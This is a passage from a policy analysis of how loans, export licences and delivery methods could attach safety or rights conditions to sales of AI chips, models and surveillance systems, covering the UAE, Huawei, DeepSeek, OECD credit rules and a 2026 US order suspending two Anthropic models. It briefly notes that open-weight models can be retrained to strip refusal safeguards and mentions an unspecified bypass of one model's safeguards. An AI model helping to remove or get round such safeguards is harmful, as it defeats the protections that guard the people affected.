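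The package almost certainly gave the UAE a capability it would otherwise have had to wait for. The country could not lawfully have bought these chips in large numbers without American permission, and Huawei could not yet supply replacements.

### Huawei's offers in Malaysia, the Gulf and Africa

The best-known Huawei deal collapsed within a day. In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI equipment by 2026. A Malaysian company, Skyvast, was to run the project using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Teo's office then withdrew the remarks about Huawei, Bloomberg reported. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. The trade ministry said the government had not developed or endorsed the project.

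The announcement came six days after BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That may explain why Malaysia backed away, but Teo's office gave no reason. The price and any credit terms are unknown. A private buyer could still have gone ahead with a purchase, but the episode is not evidence that one did.

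In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Huawei had not completed any of these deals and the UAE had shown no interest. Huawei also offered customers remote access to a more powerful system in China, because it did not have enough of its newer chips to export. A customer that accepted remote access would have no hardware of its own, and its data would be on computers in China.

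Supply was the main obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Kessler was defending American export controls, but Huawei's small offers are consistent with his estimate. They also weaken the argument that the UAE would have bought from China if Washington had refused. Such a purchase was unlikely in 2025, though it becomes more plausible as Huawei's production grows.

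In Africa, Chinese models can spread without Ascend chips. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, and it partly credited partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and Huawei, and its estimate covers chatbot use, so it does not show that African governments bought Huawei's chips or borrowed to do so. Huawei's record of financing telephone networks and cameras makes such loans plausible for AI too, but confirming them would require separate evidence.

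### What an open-weight model changes

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have released many open-weight models. Anyone can download and copy these models' parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the models on their own computers. The developer of a closed model does not release the parameters, and customers send their questions to a server that the developer or a partner controls.

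This lets the model spread without the seller's permission. A government can use DeepSeek's published models without signing a contract with Huawei or DeepSeek, and neither company can delete the government's copy. The government can also train the model further, for example to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek does not see how the government uses the model, so it cannot suspend the account of a police force that misuses the model.

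Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Ascend 910B chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, so 11 chips could barely hold the model, and in practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each. The 3,000 units announced in Malaysia could have run about 187 copies if they were single chips, or 1,500 if they were eight-chip servers. Each copy can answer many people at once, but a country that wants to offer the model to all its schools and ministries needs a large data centre.

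Huawei can therefore give the model away and charge for chips, hosting, engineers and adapting the model to a local language. The buyer then depends on Huawei for hardware and support, but not for the model. Leaving would be easier than with a closed system, because the buyer could move the model's files to Nvidia chips. It would still have to replace Huawei's equipment and rewrite any software designed for it.

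In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed models on public sale. That lead matters for the most demanding work, such as finding flaws in software, and American companies can charge for it. But a government that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one about as capable as the best closed models were some months earlier, if it has the chips to run it.

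G42 wants open models as well as American chips. In July 2026, it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called the most advanced open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

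## Can the terms of a deal control the spread of more capable AI?

Washington got G42 to give up Huawei's equipment because G42 wanted American chips. In principle, a supplier or lender could demand other things in the same way, such as independent audits, a ban on face recognition at demonstrations, or safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The argument for controlling AI through the terms of deals has five premises:

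1. Some buyers cannot get the system they want without the finance or the package.
2. The supplier or lender therefore has leverage over them.
3. It will use that leverage to ask for safety or respect for rights.
4. The buyer cannot get the same capability elsewhere without the condition.
5. Somebody can see a breach and respond to it.

A condition works only if all five hold for the deal in question.

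### Who needs the finance

Poorer governments often need credit to buy surveillance systems, as Pakistan did for Islamabad's cameras. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) predicts that, in much of the world, success with newer AI will depend less on having the most powerful model than on offering reliable infrastructure, suitable applications and the money to pay for them. Beraja and colleagues found that the autocracies and weak democracies that import Chinese face recognition tend to be those with little AI investment of their own. These governments probably need an outside supplier, though not necessarily credit.

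Some buyers do not need a loan. Serbia paid for its cameras from the state budget. The UAE needed an export licence more than credit, so the US government attached its conditions to the licence.

### How much a subsidy can buy

A lender's leverage depends on how much its loan is worth to the buyer. Suppose a government wants to buy a $100 million package of chips, software and support on credit, repaying the principal in ten equal yearly instalments. Commercial banks would charge it 8 per cent interest, while the supplier's export credit agency offers 3 per cent. In the table, the yearly interest savings are discounted at 8 per cent, as in a grant element calculation.

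| Year | Debt at start ($m) | Interest at 8% ($m) | Interest at 3% ($m) | Saving ($m) | Value today ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All 10 years | | 44.0 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 20.6 |

The subsidy is worth $20.6 million. If a rival offers an equally good package for $100 million at the market rate with no conditions, the buyer should accept any safeguard that costs it less than the subsidy. An independent auditor at $1 million a year would cost $6.7 million in today's money, so the buyer would still be much better off with the subsidized deal. But if the interior ministry thinks tracking the opposition is worth $5 million a year, a ban on doing so would mean losing $33.6 million in value, and the buyer would choose the rival. Subsidies therefore secure safeguards most easily from governments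 that never planned to do what the safeguards forbid.

The limit also moves with the rival's offer.

| Rival's offer for an equally good package | Most the buyer would give up for the subsidised loan ($m) |
|---|---|
| $100 million at 8% | 20.6 |
| $90 million at 8% | 10.6 |
| $100 million at 3% | 0 |
| $70 million at 8% | Less than nothing (−9.4) |

The last case is realistic for cameras and networks because, according to CSIS, Huawei's and ZTE's prices are often 30 to 40 per cent below Western ones. Against a rival that cheap, the subsidised seller would lose the sale even without conditions, unless its product was worth at least $9.4 million more to the buyer. For frontier AI, product quality may matter more than the loan.

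These figures depend heavily on the market rate. If the government could borrow at 6 per cent, the subsidy would be worth only $13.2 million. A government that no bank will lend to, however, cannot get the system without the public loan, so it may accept much stricter terms.

### What lenders have asked for

The record gives little reason to expect lenders to set conditions on safety or rights. The known conditions on deals in Islamabad, Ecuador and the UAE mainly concerned whose equipment the buyer used and who else could get the technology. None is known to restrict what police may do to the people they film. EXIM describes its financing for AI exports in terms of American content and the likelihood of repayment, and lists no condition on safety or rights.

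An export bank that imposes a condition may lose the sale it exists to promote. Lenders are more likely to impose conditions that also serve their own country. The US government, for example, clearly has much more at stake when a foreign customer uses an American model to attack American networks than when a foreign police force photographs a demonstration.

### Can the buyer go elsewhere?

The terms of a deal have less effect when the buyer can turn to another supplier, as buyers of camera systems usually can. Serbia's interior ministry looked to Japanese, Russian and Swedish companies for face recognition software after buying Huawei's cameras, so a ban on one company's software would have made little difference. Advanced chips are harder to replace, and Washington's conditions on G42 worked partly because Huawei could not make a comparable offer.

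AI models are easier to replace than chips, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The Carnegie Endowment warns that "good enough" and cheaper Chinese products could become the default choice in many countries. It notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release. Individuals needed little finance from a supplier to use it, although their downloads don't show what governments will buy. Khalid (2026) argues in *Open source ecosystems defeat Washington’s attempts at technological partition* that developers' use of open models is already undermining American efforts to make countries choose a side.

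One reply is that a delay can be useful even if the buyer eventually gets the capability. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, restricting access to it for a few months gives software makers time to fix them. But a delay would do little to protect protesters from being identified, because police can already buy face recognition good enough to do that.

China may also make its own models harder to get abroad. In July 2026 officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China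 Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the full draft, which also covers biomedicine and solar power, would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others.

PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China justifies the controls on grounds of national security, not the rights of people abroad. If they take effect, a buyer that refuses American conditions might have to ask Beijing for permission to buy Chinese technology instead. It could still use models that are already public, and more may be released. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing seems to want some control over these releases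 without stopping them.

### Five ways to deliver a capability

Whether anybody can see a breach and respond to it depends mostly on how the supplier delivers the capability.

| Delivery | What the supplier or its government can refuse beforehand | What it can observe during use | What it can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment sold outright | The sale or the export licence | Little, unless the contract allows inspections | Repairs, spare parts and updates |
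| Equipment on credit | The sale, the licence or the loan | Whatever reports and inspections the loan requires | Money not yet paid out and the low interest rate, but not the equipment |
| Leased data centre | The lease, and particular customers | Who rents the computers and how heavily they use them | Access, as long as the operator controls the building |
| Hosted model | An account, or particular uses | Requests and answers, within the limits of privacy promises | The model itself, within hours |
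| Open weights | Publication, and chips to run the model on | Almost nothing | Future versions and technical help, but not existing copies |

A loan adds only limited control. In the example above, if the buyer breached the terms after five years and the lender raised the interest rate to 8 per cent, the buyer would lose only the remaining saving, worth $6.3 million. Demanding immediate repayment would hurt the buyer more only if it could not borrow the money elsewhere. A lender keeps more influence if it pays for the system in stages and inspects it before each payment, but once it has paid the supplier, the chips or cameras keep working whatever the buyer does.

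Suppliers can withdraw hosted models much faster than a lender could recall hardware such as the 4,000 cameras in Mauritius. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. and also covered the company's foreign employees. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

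China's draft rules cover models that run on servers abroad but exclude access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. A Chinese company can cut off an API customer later, so the state has less need to vet each one beforehand.

Even a supplier that can see a breach may not want to report it. In Uganda, Huawei's technicians allegedly helped the police spy. Mountain View learned from an audit, not from Flock Safety, that outsiders were searching its records. A condition is more convincing when someone other than the seller checks compliance and publishes the result.

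A complete shutdown can also harm people who had no part in the misuse. Turning off Ecuador's ECU 911 because its cameras were misused would have left people without ambulances. Such a threat is hard to believe, and it becomes less credible as a package includes more services. Suspending one function, such as face recognition, would be a more credible penalty, but the contract and the software would have to allow it from the start.

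### The rules on export credit

Governments already have an agreement that limits how they finance exports. The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) covers loans, guarantees and insurance with repayment terms of two years or more. Its 11 participants include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Korea, but not China. The OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* explains that this is a gentlemen's agreement, though credits that follow it gain protection under world trade rules on subsidies.

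The buyer must normally pay at least 15 per cent in advance, start repaying the principal within a year and finish within 15 years. Lenders must charge at least a reference interest rate and a premium for risk. The loan must not outlast the equipment or the project it serves. AI chips may be competitive for only a few years, so a strict lender would want a short loan, but a generous lender could justify a longer one by citing the life of the building.

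China Eximbank's loan to Mauritius Telecom would have failed these tests because it had a 20-year term and seven years without principal payments. A participant could offer terms that soft only as tied aid. The gift share of tied aid must be at least 35 per cent, or 50 per cent for the least developed countries, and richer developing countries such as Mauritius are normally excluded. Tied aid is also meant for projects that cannot pay for themselves. A police camera network earns little and could therefore qualify, while a data centre that rents out computing power should usually earn enough to be ineligible.

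China's absence from the agreement mainly affects how participants compete. Participants may match a non-participant's terms after notifying each other and making reasonable efforts to verify those terms, so EXIM could match a soft Chinese loan. But if both sides offer the same subsidy, neither can use it to persuade the borrower to accept a safeguard. The participants also agreed on looser terms in 2023, a reform that Atkins's *Coming to an Arrangement* links to competition from China and India.

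The Arrangement does not cover military equipment, and it may not cover some AI sales either. Business at OECD, a lobby group, has complained that it leaves out AI, cloud and software services. The text applies to services as well as goods, but it covers only credit repaid over two years or more, so it may miss services that customers pay for by monthly subscription.

Most of the rules aim to stop governments from outbidding each other with cheap credit, not to control how buyers behave. The exception is coal, where the participants have banned support for new power stations unless they capture their carbon emissions. China promised in 2021 to stop building coal plants abroad, shortly before the participants agreed on their ban, although some Chinese projects already under way continued. Rival lenders can therefore adopt similar limits without signing the same agreement. A similar limit on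 surveillance would be harder to write, because a coal plant is easy to identify, while the same camera can serve an ambulance service or a secret police force.

The OECD's separate *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024) covers the harm that financed projects may do. It tells lenders to screen applications and look more closely where severe human rights harm is likely, whatever the size of the loan. Lenders can refuse support, or attach conditions before or after committing the money. They should then monitor compliance and act on breaches as the contract allows. These procedures are most of what a condition on AI would need, and they apply to EXIM too because the United States is an OECD member.

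It is not legally binding, however, as OECD's *Environmental and social due diligence* states, and China is not among the members that follow it. Its examples of severe harm include torture and forced labour but not surveillance. It also deals with exports to an identified location. That suits a data centre, but a model that police stations use over the internet may have no such location, and the people it harms may live far from the servers.

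### The rules on export control

Export controls apply even when the buyer pays cash. Many governments coordinate theirs through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, not including China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists have included some spyware-related technology and equipment for monitoring internet traffic since 2013, but not ordinary street cameras. Changing the lists requires consensus, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

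The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation goes further on surveillance. A national authority can require a licence for an unlisted product specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines exclude cameras that film people in public places but say that software for analysing stored video could be covered. A European company could therefore sell the cameras for a safe city system without a licence but might need one for the face recognition software. The regulation does not apply to a Chinese company exporting from China.

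American controls reach further abroad because they can cover products made elsewhere with American technology. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that cannot receive such technology without a licence. It has included Huawei and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua since 2019, and CloudWalk since 2020. The list makes it harder for these companies to get parts, but it does not generally prohibit foreign cities from buying their cameras. Licences for advanced chips give the US government more direct control over buyers, and a sensible lender waits for the licence before paying out a loan. In 2020 the department said it would consider human rights in most licence decisions, but that review does not cover sales that need no licence, such as those to the approved buyers in the UAE.

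### Why buyers want more than one supplier

A supplier's government can use its leverage for purposes that have nothing to do with safety. The order to Anthropic cut off foreign customers who had broken no rule. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It also said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but a foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service whether or not the company was right. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as a policy reversal. A later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by December 2026.

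A contract can limit the power to suspend service by listing the grounds for suspension and promising notice, but a national security order will normally override it. Buyers can protect themselves better by keeping a second supplier or a downloaded model in reserve. *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the country's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has said it will not align with either Washington or Beijing on AI. Each buyer that keeps an alternative becomes less dependent on any one supplier's conditions, including the good ones. Using leverage for trade or diplomacy therefore leaves less of it for safety.

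Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, explains why American advice often has little effect. Many governments want options rather than an alliance. They see the warnings as geopolitical, partly because Western companies and security agencies have long sold or used spyware themselves. Jili accepts that the risks are real and that governments also use these tools to monitor protests, but argues that a warning about hidden dangers from China does not address the crime, weak policing or tight budget that led a government to buy the technology.

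Kenya, Jili's main example, fits the argument about demand better than the one about finance. Jili says a concessional loan from China Eximbank paid for Huawei's system, but Kenya's parliamentary records describe credit from Safaricom. An error about the loan would not affect the point that the Westgate attack put the government under pressure to act visibly and fast.

Unlike a warning, a conditional loan gives the buyer something in return. But it would meet the same suspicion as a warning if the conditions applied only to Chinese equipment, or if the lender's own companies could ignore them. Jili also observes that bundled offers narrow the procedures governments use to choose and oversee a system. Lenders could require governments to restore some of those procedures, such as an open tender, a published contract and full access for state auditors. These conditions would be a small burden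 on an honest ministry. They would also help local auditors, courts and journalists detect abuse, so that enforcement would not depend on a foreign bank. In Mauritius, a loan clause guaranteeing auditors full access might have let them read the leases.

### From cameras to advanced models

The camera deals are a good guide to how governments bargain, but a less reliable guide to what happens afterwards, because misused cameras mostly harm people in the country that bought them, while a model that is good at finding software flaws can help its user attack people anywhere. Beraja and colleagues want AI trade regulated like trade in other products with global externalities, meaning harms to people outside the deal. They had face recognition in mind, but the case is stronger for models that can do damage across borders, and supplier countries have more reason to act on it.

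AI suppliers may also have more influence over buyers than camera makers do, because chips and models become outdated much faster than cameras. Ecuador's network ran for years after its supplier's support ended. A buyer that wants to keep up with AI has to return every year or two, and the supplier can check whether the buyer met the old conditions before agreeing to the next sale. But a buyer that is satisfied with last year's capability has no need to return.

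Advanced AI is much harder to control than a surveillance system because models can be copied. Watching a city takes thousands of cameras, months of building work and trained staff, which a parliament or journalists can notice. Someone can copy an open-weight model in hours, and two servers may be enough to run it. A government could meet every condition on its $100 million data centre and still run the same model, with its safeguards removed, on a few machines it had bought for cash.
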